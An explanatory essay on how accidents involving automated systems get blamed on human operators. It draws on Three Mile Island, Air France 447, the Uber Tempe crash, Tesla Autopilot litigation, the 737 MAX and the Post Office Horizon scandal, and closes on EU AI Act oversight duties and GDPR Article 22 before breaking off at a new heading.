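# Blaming operator error and the accountability of humans overseeing AI

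## What accident research says about operator error

Operator error is an explanation that blames an accident on something the person at the controls did or failed to do. It is often the first explanation given for a plane crash, a chemical leak or a reactor accident. Since about 1980, sociologists, psychologists and engineers have argued that this explanation is usually incomplete and often unfair, because the person at the controls had little power to prevent what happened. Their work began with industrial plants and cockpits, but it also applies to overseers, the people whose job is to monitor, approve or correct what an automated system does. When the system fails, the overseer is the person closest to the damage, as the safety driver was when an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

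Much of this research goes back to the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. In *Human Factors in Large-Scale Technological Systems' Accidents*, Meshkati (1991) groups it with the Bhopal gas leak and the Chernobyl explosion as accidents that people blamed mainly on operator error but that further investigation traced to a combination of causes. Three Mile Island is a hard case for anyone defending operators, because the people in the control room did make the accident worse.

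### The accident at Three Mile Island

The reactor had two water circuits. Water in the primary circuit ran through the core under high pressure and picked up its heat. The steam generators transferred that heat to a secondary circuit, where water boiled into steam that drove the turbine. A core needs cooling even after the chain reaction stops, because decaying fission products keep producing heat for days.

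At 4 a.m. on March 28, two maintenance workers were trying to clear a blocked pipe in the equipment that purifies the secondary water. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish writes in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that they accidentally choked off the whole secondary flow. In the sociologist Charles Perrow's account, as summarized in Ohio University's *Book Review*, the trigger was probably a false control signal, after perhaps a cup of water had leaked from some seals. Either way, the turbine and then the reactor shut down automatically, and emergency pumps started to feed the secondary circuit.

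Those pumps were pushing against closed valves. Workers had shut the valves for maintenance two days earlier and nobody had reopened them. The operators checked the pumps and saw that they were running. Two lights on the panel could have shown them that the valves were closed, but a repair tag hung over one of the lights, and eight minutes passed before anyone noticed.

Because the heat could not escape, pressure in the primary circuit rose and a relief valve opened, as designed, but then stuck open. A light on the panel indicated that the valve had closed, because the light registered the command to close, not the valve's position. Over the next 140 minutes, some 32,000 gallons of cooling water escaped, about a third of the total.

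No instrument measured how much water was left around the core. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a gauge had seemed unnecessary because the reactor vessel was always full in normal operation. The staff relied instead on the water level in the pressurizer, a tank on the primary circuit that holds water with steam above it. They assumed that if the pressurizer had enough water, the core did too. But steam was now forming in the core, and the pressurizer level rose while the core was losing water.

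High-pressure injection pumps had meanwhile begun to flood the core, and the operators saw the pressurizer filling. A full pressurizer has no steam left to absorb shocks, and pipes may burst, so standard procedure was to reduce the injection. The operators did so (Elish writes that they shut the pumps off), and the core kept boiling dry. About two hours into the accident, someone who had just arrived in the control room worked out what was wrong. Roughly half the core melted. The containment building held, and the accident killed nobody directly.

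President Carter's commission of inquiry, chaired by the mathematician John Kemeny, found the equipment good enough that "except for human failures" the major accident would have been a minor incident. The Los Angeles Times had already run the front-page headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error" within two weeks of the accident. Time's *Human error is to blame* summarized an investigation that found the operators had turned a fairly minor glitch into a potential disaster and refused to believe instruments showing that the core was dangerously hot. The Kemeny commission also described "systemic" problems and a bad "mindset" at the plant, and it recommended designing control rooms to suit the people who work in them. Elish complains that the public never took up this half of the finding.

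### Why the safeguards failed together

Perrow counted four failures within thirteen seconds: the lost secondary flow, the closed valves, the stuck relief valve and the misleading light. In a later encyclopedia entry, *Accidents, Normal*, he points out that three of them had happened before and that the operators could easily have handled any of the four alone. From this he drew the idea of a normal accident, one that a system's own structure makes unavoidable sooner or later. Such accidents can be rare, and Perrow compared them to dying, which is normal even though each of us does it only once.

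Two properties produce such accidents. A system has interactive complexity when separate small failures can combine in ways that its designers did not foresee and that its operators cannot understand for some critical period. It has tight coupling when one part quickly affects the next, the order of steps is fixed, and there is little slack or time in which to improvise. Complexity defeats the safeguards and baffles the staff, and coupling then spreads the damage before anyone has caught up. Perrow sorted whole industries by the two properties:

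| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | Dams, rail transport | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft, space missions |
| Loose coupling | Assembly lines, trade schools, the post office | Universities, research firms |

Only the systems in the top right-hand cell, where interactions are surprising and failures are hard to stop, are prone to normal accidents. A dam can fail fast and kill thousands, but engineers can see what broke. Interactions in a university are often surprising, but they do little harm because a dean can reverse a decision and a colleague can take over a class.

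They also put their operators in an impossible position. Tight coupling requires central control, with fixed rules that everyone follows at once, but complexity requires people on the spot who can depart from the rules when something unforeseen happens. Perrow saw no way for an organization to do both well. The operators at Three Mile Island followed the rule about the pressurizer on a night when it was wrong. Perrow's summary was that "the system caused the accident, not the operators" (quoted in the blog essay *High-reliability organizations*).

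After an accident, engineers usually add another alarm or backup. Perrow thought this could backfire, because each addition can itself fail and can interact with the other parts. One of the four failures at Three Mile Island was in a newly installed safety device, and the procedure that protected the pressurizer also worked directly against the pumps that protected the core. *Normal Accidents*, Perrow's book on the subject, observes that tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown at Chernobyl. The political scientist Scott Sagan later extended the argument to the US nuclear arsenal. The argument is only about what can happen, and aviation shows its limits. Airliners are full of backups and automation, yet Perrow himself grants that commercial flying is about as safe as anything risky can be.

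Three Mile Island may not have been a normal accident in Perrow's sense. The blocked purifying equipment had given trouble for weeks, and managers had chosen not to shut the reactor down to fix it. They had also directed workers to test valves and document the tests in ways that cut corners. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, which applies the lessons of past disasters to AI, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) call it a misconception that such events come from unforeseeable interactions, and argue that people knew about the hazards and did not act. Perrow himself counts few accidents as normal. He classes Bhopal, Chernobyl, the Challenger shuttle and the Exxon Valdez oil spill as avoidable accidents in which designers, managers and workers made large mistakes.

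This dispute mainly affects how much blame managers deserve, because they are excused if the accident was inevitable but not if they ignored a warning. It changes little for operators, since both readings place most of the causes above them.

The British psychologist James Reason's distinction between active failures and latent conditions fits the second reading. An active failure is an unsafe act by someone in direct contact with the system, such as cutting back the injection, and its effects show almost at once. A latent condition is a weakness that design, management or maintenance created earlier and that goes unnoticed until something triggers it. Three Mile Island had many, including the closed valves, the light wired to the command, the missing gauge, and the training that taught operators to fear a full pressurizer above all. In Reason's view, operators mostly inherit the conditions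 for an accident from other people. Replacing the operators removes the active failure but leaves the latent conditions in place for the next shift.

Reason's picture of this became known as the Swiss cheese model. Each defense is a slice of cheese with holes in it. When a hazard gets through one slice, the next usually stops it. An accident happens when the holes in all the slices line up.

Kroll and colleagues object that the model assumes random failure. Suppose each of two backup pumps is out of action on one day in a hundred. If the outages are independent, both pumps are out on one day in ten thousand. If a single maintenance routine disables both, they are out together on one day in a hundred, and the second pump adds no protection. At Three Mile Island, workers had closed the valves that connected both emergency feedwater pumps to the system during the same round of maintenance. Reason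 himself traced the holes to decisions by managers and designers, which are not random. The objection still applies to the picture, and to the many safety assessments that multiply small probabilities as if the failures were independent.

### Why the operators' choices made sense to them

Perrow and Reason explain why the trap existed, but neither quite explains why trained people fell into it and stayed there for two hours. Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher who has also flown airliners, thinks explaining that is the real work of an investigation. He contrasts an old view, in which the investigation ends when it finds human error, with a new view, in which that finding is where the inquiry starts. In the new view, people at work do what seems reasonable given their goals, their knowledge and where their attention is, so an investigator has to reconstruct the situation as they saw it until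 their actions make sense.

Reconstructed this way, the operators' worst decision looks almost dutiful. Their panel showed that the relief valve was closed, the pressurizer was filling, and they had been trained in what to do when that happened. Perrow adds that the designers had not imagined that steam in the core could produce misleading readings, or that the fuel's zirconium cladding could react with the water. Experts advising on the recovery told the governor's side that no such reaction would happen.

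Dekker warns mainly against hindsight bias, the tendency of people who know how something ended to overrate how foreseeable it was. In an example from Perrow, federal inspectors declared a Union Carbide plant in West Virginia very safe. Shortly afterwards it leaked toxic gas. The inspectors went back, found "an accident waiting to happen" and fined the company. Perrow also faults investigators for blaming an accident on conditions they find at the scene without visiting plants that had the same conditions and no accident.

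Some evidence counts against this charitable reconstruction. If Time's summary is right, the operators disbelieved instruments that showed a dangerously hot core. Perrow explains that people under pressure make a tentative guess about what is wrong, then forget it was a guess when the first results seem to fit, so later contradictions look like mysteries. That is plausible, and it describes most of us. But reckless acts, like honest mistakes, can make sense to the people who commit them, so Dekker's method of showing why an act made sense at the time cannot by itself settle who deserves blame. Hospitals and airlines have tried to separate the two with a rule known as just culture, which excuses honest mistakes but not recklessness.

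In her short paper "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge considers designers who regard people as unreliable and automate as much of their work as possible. People are left with the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate, which are the hardest and least predictable. They must also watch the machine and take over when it fails, and better automation leaves them less prepared to do this. Taking over requires practised skill, which fades when the machine does the work every day. It also requires a current picture of the process, which people build by controlling it. And it requires steady attention to a display on which almost nothing happens, which even a motivated person can keep up for only about half an hour.

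Researchers later named two of the resulting habits. Automation complacency is the tendency to monitor an automated system less closely when it usually works. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence shows it is wrong.

The operators at Three Mile Island trusted a light they should have doubted, which comes close to automation bias. They also overrode an automatic pump they should have left alone. The journalist Mike Gray concluded in a 1999 documentary that the automatic systems would have saved the plant if the operators had not touched the pumps. But the designers had put people in the control room to handle problems the automation did not cover, and the stuck valve was one of them. Advice to trust the machines more would have corrected the second error but encouraged the first, and advice to trust them less would have had the opposite effect.

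### The moral crumple zone

By the 1980s, researchers had good reasons to distrust the verdict of operator error, but it persisted. Perrow attributed this to self-interest. If the operators are at fault, a company only has to replace or retrain them and can leave the plant as it is.

Elish thinks self-interest is only part of the explanation. She defines a moral crumple zone as a person who absorbs the moral and legal responsibility for an automated system's failure despite having had limited control over it. A car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the driver, while a moral crumple zone "protects the integrity of the technological system, at the expense of the ...". It can form without anyone setting out to find a scapegoat, because the way a company divides the work, regulators write the rules and reporters tell the story can make the machine seem faultless and the human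 seem defective.

Her most detailed example is Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330 that crashed into the Atlantic on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The autopilot cannot work without airspeed readings, so it disconnected, and the flight computers switched to a mode in which they no longer prevent a stall. One of the junior pilots pulled the nose up, although the right response to a stall is to push it down.

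The aircraft's design then made recovery harder. The two control sticks did not move together, so neither pilot could feel that the other was doing the opposite. The angle between the wing and the oncoming air, normally about 3 degrees, reached 41. At that angle the computer rejected the reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was correct, the reading became valid again and the warning came back. The aircraft hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the tubes froze.

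French investigators listed the frozen tubes, the feedback from the aircraft, and the crew's training and responses, but American headlines led with the crew. CNN mentioned only in the second half of its story that Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the tubes, though not yet on this aircraft.

Elish traces the blame placed on pilots to the way regulators certify autopilots. US federal rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, and courts have consistently upheld this, however much of the flying the computers do. An autopilot need not work in all conditions and counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. Decades of research, including Bainbridge's, show that people are bad at such sudden handovers, but certification covers only the equipment, not the handover. So when an accident arises from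 the interaction between pilot and autopilot, the autopilot has met its standard, which leaves the pilot as the only component that can have malfunctioned.

This is the strongest part of her case, because anyone can check it against the rules. Her claim about public blame is based on a few headlines about accidents she selected, and she limits it to perceptions of fault, mainly American ones, not legal liability. She also concedes that the pilots of Flight 447 had enough information to react and, in principle, enough time, but she argues that years of monitoring automated aircraft had left them unprepared to use either.

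Not every automated system produces a crumple zone. Elish's counterexample is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine that massively overdosed patients in at least six accidents in the mid-1980s. When a technician typed certain commands quickly, the machine delivered radiation but displayed an error suggesting that it had not, so the technician would repeat the dose. The technicians escaped blame. The New York Times attributed the accidents to a "Computer Mistake", and the lawsuits targeted the manufacturer.

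She uses the contrast to identify three conditions under which she expects a crumple zone. The first is a sudden, public accident that people want explained within days. News of the Therac-25 came out nearly two years after the first overdose, when months of inquiry had already pointed to the manufacturer. The second is an operator who can see the trouble but lacks the information, authority or practice to get out of it. The crews at Three Mile Island and on Flight 447 were in this position, whereas the Therac technicians had no sign that anything was wrong except patients' complaints of pain. The third is a system that works largely as designed. The plant and the aircraft did so, apart from a jammed valve and some frozen tubes, but the Therac-25 plainly did not.

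A crumple zone therefore forms most easily around a person who could see the emergency and had some means, however inadequate, of acting on it. People more easily forget how small an overseer's chance to intervene was when that chance is highly visible.

### The problem of many hands

When the causes of an accident are spread across a system, there may be nobody who has to answer for it. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described this problem of "many hands" in 1996 as one of four barriers to accountability in computing. The others were the habit of treating bugs as inevitable, the habit of blaming the computer, and software companies' ownership of their products without liability for them. Her example was again the Therac-25, in which so many people had a part, from programmers to executives, that the responsibility of the key individuals was obscured. Perrow's theory is very vulnerable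 to this concern, because he wrote that in the pure form of a normal accident no one did anything seriously wrong, including designers and managers. A company's lawyers could use that claim to argue against liability, which could leave injured people with no one to hold accountable.

Elish argues that when responsibility is hard to locate, people fill the gap by blaming the nearest operator. Blaming that person is how the problem of many hands appears in practice, and it does nothing to solve the problem. Elish is right about this, but the argument shows only that blaming the nearest operator is a bad answer.

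Perrow wanted the owners of risky systems to bear the full cost of accidents, so that taking risks becomes expensive for them. Nissenbaum favored strict liability for faulty software, under which the producer pays for the harm even if no one can prove carelessness. Both proposals avoid the problem of many hands by holding the organization responsible, but they leave open who inside it should have known better. Kroll and colleagues address this by asking organizations to keep requirements and responsibilities traceable, so that a named person is responsible for each decision before anything goes wrong.

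The objection also wrongly assumes that each person's responsibility shrinks as more people share it. Two people who each could and should have prevented an accident are both fully answerable for it. An unusually large number of people were in that position at Three Mile Island. Somebody decided to keep the reactor running with the purifying equipment blocked, somebody approved the shortcuts in valve testing, and somebody accepted a light that showed only the command sent to a valve as evidence that the valve had closed. These people all had more time to think than the operators had that morning.

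## Four cases in which a person answered for an automated system

Whether it is fair to blame someone for an accident depends largely on what they could have done about it. In the cases below, two drivers could have avoided their crashes by watching the road. Two airline crews had moments to diagnose a fault in software that Boeing had barely described to pilots. Hundreds of British sub-postmasters had no way to check the computer records used to convict them.

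### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental self-driving system was on its second lap of a test route in Tempe. Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat. Uber's rules required her to watch the road with her hands hovering over the wheel and her foot over the brake, and to take over in an emergency. Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The car hit her at 39 mph and killed her.

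The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, and the software classified her as a vehicle. Over the next four seconds, the software changed its classification several times between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. Each change erased the record of where she had been, so the software kept predicting that she would stay still or travel along the next lane. Uber had not designed the software to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

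The software predicted a collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Avoiding it would have taken braking harder than 0.71 g (71 percent of the acceleration due to gravity), the most Uber allowed the system to apply. In that situation the software held off braking for one second, to guard against false alarms and to let the driver take over, but it did not alert the driver when the delay began. By the end of that second, the system could no longer avoid a crash within the braking limit, and Uber had designed it not to brake hard merely to soften an impact, so it sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown.

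The speeds in the car's log show how much room was left to stop at each point. The stopping distances below assume no reaction time and braking at 0.92 g, which police found the car could achieve on that road.

| Seconds before impact | Event | Speed | Distance left | Distance needed to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg | 44.3 mph | 360 ft | 71 ft |
| 3.9 | Car comes out of a curve; Herzberg has just entered the next lane | 44.8 mph | 249 ft | 73 ft |
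| 1.2 | Software predicts a collision and holds off braking | 43.2 mph | 73 ft | 68 ft |
| About 1.0 | Vasquez looks up | 42.7 mph | 60 ft | 66 ft |
| 0.2 | Alert sounds | 40.5 mph | 12 ft | 60 ft |

(The NTSB's own figures for the first two distances are slightly shorter, 350 and 243 feet.)

When the car was 1.2 seconds and 73 feet from impact, it could have stopped with five feet to spare, but only by braking harder than the software's limit of 0.71 g, at which it needed about 88 feet. It would cover those five feet in less than a tenth of a second. Uber's design therefore left the emergency to a human when no human could have reacted fast enough to stop the car in time.

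But Vasquez was not supposed to wait for the software. The NTSB found that the streetlights were bright enough and that nothing blocked her view. Even an attentive driver might have missed Herzberg while the car was still in the curve, but from 3.9 seconds before impact she was where drivers normally look. The NTSB calculated that full braking within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped the car in time. It seems to have subtracted the two seconds needed to stop from the time to impact. That is too strict, because a car covers less ground in two seconds of braking than at full speed. Calculating from the distances instead gives about 2.6 seconds. American road designers usually allow drivers 2.5 seconds to notice a hazard and start braking, so a slow driver would have had almost no time to spare, though even late braking would have made the impact less severe. The NTSB concluded that an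 attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or lessen its severity.

Vasquez was not paying attention. Her phone account had been streaming a television show since before the car left the garage. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes, and her final glance began six seconds before impact and lasted five seconds. On the previous lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same stretch of road. She told investigators that she had been using Uber's tablet, but its log showed no activity. Her lawyers later told a court that she was looking at a work messaging program on a company phone while the show played on the passenger seat, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*.

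Uber had removed most of the other protections. About five months before the crash, it stopped putting a second employee beside the driver, which let it run more cars. It also disabled Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes could not prioritize between two sets of commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. Its automatic braking avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. A carmaker's simulation with ideal sensors is weak evidence by itself, but a British research center got similar results with a real car and a dummy.

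Uber could also have known what its operators were doing. A camera faced Vasquez throughout the trip, but supervisors rarely reviewed such recordings. When they did, over the 11 months to February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the company's ban on phones. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings. She had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode and had earned a performance reward. Uber also trained its operators to look out for jaywalkers, so the company knew about the hazard that its software was not designed to account for.

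The NTSB gave Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor safety management, Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight as contributing factors. It also called Vasquez's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. Complacency better explains why a driver's eyes would wander than why a show was already playing when the trip began. Still, a company that asks one person to watch a mostly reliable machine for hours should expect some drivers to stop watching, and Uber already had proof that some of its drivers had.

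Only the driver, Vasquez, faced criminal charges. Wamsley (2019) reported in *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car* that an Arizona prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation", although the decision did not rule out charges against individual managers. Uber settled with Herzberg's family. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' supervised probation. Her lawyer argued that once Uber put her in the car alone, a crash was only a matter of time. The prosecutor answered that she had "one job and one job only", which was to keep her eyes on the road. Both arguments were largely right. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put the second employee back in the car, left Volvo's braking on and installed cameras that alerted drivers who looked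 away.

### Key Largo, 2019

George McGee bought a Tesla Model S partly to help with his 100-mile drive between Boca Raton and Key Largo. Its Autopilot could steer and keep a set speed, but the driver had to watch the road and be ready to brake. On April 25, 2019, a few miles from home, McGee pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62 mph, above Autopilot's 45 mph limit for that road. A dashboard message warned that cruise control would not brake. About a minute later, while he was reaching for a phone he had dropped, the car ran a stop sign and hit a parked SUV. The SUV struck Naibel Benavides Leon and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, killing her and severely injuring him.

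The car's sensors had registered the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the SUV, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). The car gave no audible warning and did not brake. Autopilot switched itself off 1.65 seconds before the crash and showed a visual alert, but McGee was looking at the floor. The two sides disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had disabled automatic braking. McGee admitted that he would have had a clear view of the intersection from at least 1,000 feet away. At his speed, covering that distance took 11 seconds, far longer than Vasquez had.

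Benavides's estate and Angulo sued Tesla. According to the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), they said the car should have had a block on using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, a camera to check that the driver was paying attention, and automatic braking for hazards outside its lane. The missing block is the hardest of these to excuse, because Tesla's own manual restricted the steering feature to highways and limited-access roads, yet the car let McGee turn it on along a two-lane country road.

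Tesla had also recorded 23 "strikeouts" for inattention by McGee in three months. After a strikeout, he often pulled over, shifted into Park and back into Drive, and resumed using Autopilot. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida noted that Tesla logged this misuse but neither gave him more training nor significantly restricted the feature.

In August 2025 a jury found McGee 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, for a total of $243 million. McGee had already settled with the victims. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* points out that most people killed in Autopilot crashes were the drivers, and that in most states a driver who was two-thirds at fault would have collected nothing.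 Bystanders who sue can therefore expose a design fault that the driver could not.

Tesla (2025) asked the judge to set the verdict aside, arguing that McGee was the sole cause of the injuries. Judge Beth Bloom refused in February 2026 because the evidence "more than supports" the verdict, Insurance Journal reported. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, supporting Tesla's appeal, argues that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash. It also argues that cars built to brake for objects outside their lane would sometimes brake for nothing and cause other collisions. These arguments are a reasonable defense of the braking system, but they do little to justify letting Autopilot run on roads that the manual ruled out.

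Causation is a bigger problem for the plaintiffs. Their own experts conceded that blocking Autopilot would not have stopped McGee from speeding and that he might have reached for his phone anyway. Drivers without Autopilot also run that stop sign. The plaintiffs answered that he took the risk because he believed the car would stop for a parked vehicle. He testified that he believed this, but also that he knew stopping at signs was his job. A jury could reasonably put most of the fault on him and a substantial part on Tesla.

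The appeal was still pending before the federal appeals court in Atlanta in July 2026. That month the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to throw out the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to about $128 million, three times the compensation. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* (2026) adds that the trial judge had sanctioned Tesla in October 2025 for "willful" violations. Tesla had told the victims' side that certain crash records did not exist, but an outside researcher retrieved them.

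Drivers in other Autopilot crashes have less of an excuse. In 2026, the NTSB found that a Texas driver had overridden Autopilot by flooring the accelerator of a Tesla that hit a house and killed a 76-year-old woman (Law360, *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*).

### The Boeing 737 MAX, 2018–2019

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea in October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa in March 2019. Together the crashes killed 346 people. On both flights, software called MCAS (the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had added it because the 737 MAX's engines, which were larger and further forward than those on older 737s, tended to lift the nose when it was already high.

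The aircraft had two sensors that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, but MCAS relied on only one. If that sensor wrongly showed a steep angle, the software moved the horizontal tail for up to about ten seconds to lower the nose. Pilots could reverse the movement with a switch on the control column, but MCAS could start again five seconds after they released it.

Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and regulators let pilots of older 737s move to the MAX without simulator training. The Lion Air captain countered the software more than 20 times without knowing it existed. He then handed the controls to his first officer, who countered it less firmly, and the aircraft dived into the sea.

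Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognize the problem and respond within about four seconds. According to the US House transportation committee's 2020 report on the aircraft, one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and called the result catastrophic. The NTSB found in 2019 that Boeing's tests had left out the other alarms that a failed sensor sets off. On the real flights, the captain's control column shook to warn of a stall while other alerts indicated that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed.

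The crews were easy to blame because they did have a remedy. Two cockpit switches cut power to the motor that moves the tail. The evening before the first crash, a different crew had used them on the same Lion Air aircraft, reportedly at the suggestion of a third pilot in the cockpit, and had landed safely. After the first crash, Boeing stressed that a procedure for this already existed. After the second, its chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, said the pilots had not completely followed it, and Congressman Sam Graves said pilots trained in the United States would have coped.

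The Ethiopian crew did use the switches. By then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the wheel that adjusts the tail by hand against the force of the air, so they restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. They had left the engines at takeoff thrust, which made the wheel harder to turn. American and French investigators complained that Ethiopia's final report said too little about the crew's errors. The complaint has merit, but the pilots made these errors while dealing with a failure caused by Boeing's design.

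Indonesia's investigators listed nine contributing factors in the Lion Air crash, including the design of MCAS, the missing information, a badly calibrated sensor and the crew's handling. The House committee mainly blamed Boeing's assumptions and secrecy, and poor federal oversight. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to resolve a criminal charge that it had conspired to defraud the US aviation regulator. Prosecutors put only one person on trial, Mark Forkner, a former chief technical pilot accused of misleading the regulator about MCAS. His lawyers called him a scapegoat and argued that Boeing's engineers had not told him about changes to the software. A jury acquitted him in 2022.

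### Post Office Horizon, 1999–2015

Sub-postmasters are self-employed people who run local British post offices, often inside a shop. From 1999 they had to keep their accounts on Horizon, a computer system that Fujitsu supplied to the Post Office. When Horizon showed more cash than the branch held, the Post Office treated the gap as the sub-postmaster's debt, and often as theft, fraud or false accounting. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon data, and the Post Office brought most of the prosecutions. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, went to prison in 2010 while she was pregnant. The public inquiry under Sir Wyn Williams reported in 2025 that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of the scandal.

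Some of the missing money had never existed. One fault, later named after the Dalmellington branch in Scotland, could make the system record the same cash delivery more than once if the user pressed Enter again on a frozen screen. Fujitsu's staff could also change branch accounts remotely, which the Post Office denied for years. Sub-postmasters saw the totals but not the technical logs that might have explained them, and many who called the helpline were told that nobody else had the problem.

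A sub-postmaster who found an unexplained gap had to sign off the accounts to keep trading normally. Some paid the difference from their savings. Others signed figures they knew were wrong, which was false accounting, and many pleaded guilty to it in the hope of avoiding a theft charge and prison. Unlike the pilots, they had no switch that would disable the system. They were hardly overseers, since they had no authority over the software, yet their contracts made them answer for what it recorded.

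English law made their defense harder. Since 2000 the criminal courts have presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produces evidence that it was not. Previously, a 1984 statute required prosecutors who relied on computer records to show this themselves. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, recommended dropping that rule because it was a burden in routine cases, and Parliament agreed. Although the presumption is sensible for a breath-test device that an expert can examine, it worked badly for a nationwide accounting system because defendants needed its error records to raise a doubt, and those records belonged to the supplier and the prosecutor.

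In 2019 the High Court judge Peter Fraser ruled, in a lawsuit by 555 claimants, that faults in the Post Office's Horizon accounting system had caused shortfalls. The Court of Appeal overturned 39 convictions in 2021, and Parliament cleared hundreds more people by statute in 2024. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on changing the legal presumption that computers work correctly, which was still in force when the call for evidence closed in April. Any new rule has to separate complex software from everyday digital records such as text messages, or every trial that uses evidence from a phone could turn into a dispute about computing.

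### Knowledge, control and punishment

| Case | What the person knew | What the person could do | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe | The system was experimental and needed watching | Brake, with about 2.6 seconds in which to start | Conviction for endangerment; three years' probation |
| Key Largo | Stopping at the sign was his job, though he expected the car to avoid a parked vehicle | Brake, with about 11 seconds of clear view | 67 percent of the fault; a settlement with the victims |
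| 737 MAX | Lion Air's crew knew nothing of MCAS; Ethiopian's knew the procedure for cutting it off | Cut power to the tail motor, if they diagnosed the fault in time | Died in the crashes; public blame for not following procedure |
| Horizon | The figures looked wrong | Almost nothing | Debts, criminal records and, for some, prison for offenses such as theft and false accounting |

Vasquez could have prevented a death and received probation, while some sub-postmasters who had taken nothing went to prison. Access to the records explains part of the difference. Investigators obtained and published the Tempe car's log, so anyone can work out how many seconds Vasquez had to react. The Post Office prosecuted sub-postmasters using Horizon's figures, while it and Fujitsu held the evidence that those figures could be wrong.

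## Duties to keep a human in charge, and whether people can fulfil them

Uber made its driver in Tempe responsible for watching the road but did little to make sure she did. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, puts duties on companies as well. It covers systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that ranks job applicants or judges whether someone can repay a loan. The builder has to make human oversight possible, and the organization using the system has to appoint someone capable of overseeing it.

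### What European law requires

The European Commission's *Article 14*, the official online text of the Act's main provision, requires the builder to enable an overseer to interpret the system's output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system safely, and understand the system well enough to notice malfunctions. The overseer must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the only cognitive bias the Act names.

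The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the organization using the system to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority" and to give them the support they need. It does not mention time, although even a well-trained reviewer with full authority cannot do much in forty seconds per case. National law decides whether overseers are personally liable for errors they miss, since neither article imposes that liability or protects them from it.

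The Act also leaves open how well an overseer has to perform. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that effective oversight is still hard to define, as is an overseer's sufficient understanding of a system. Regulators now have more time to work this out. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027, for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2, 2028, for AI built into products such as machinery and lifts, according to CADE's *AI Omnibus enters into force across the European Union*.

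An older rule, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorized by law. Because of the word "solely", an organization could try to avoid the rule by having an employee sign whatever the computer recommends.

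The EU's Court of Justice made Article 22 harder to avoid in December 2023, when it ruled on a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit-scoring company. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, it reasoned, companies could avoid Article 22 by separating the scoring from the decision, and the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated. The court did not say how much reliance counts as strong.

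In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as a list of cases in which solely automated decisions are allowed. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this would replace a prohibition that has limited exceptions. An early draft by the member states dropped the change, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. The member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026, but talks could not begin until the European Parliament had settled its own (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*), so Article 22 still stood as written.

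### Whether requiring a human helps

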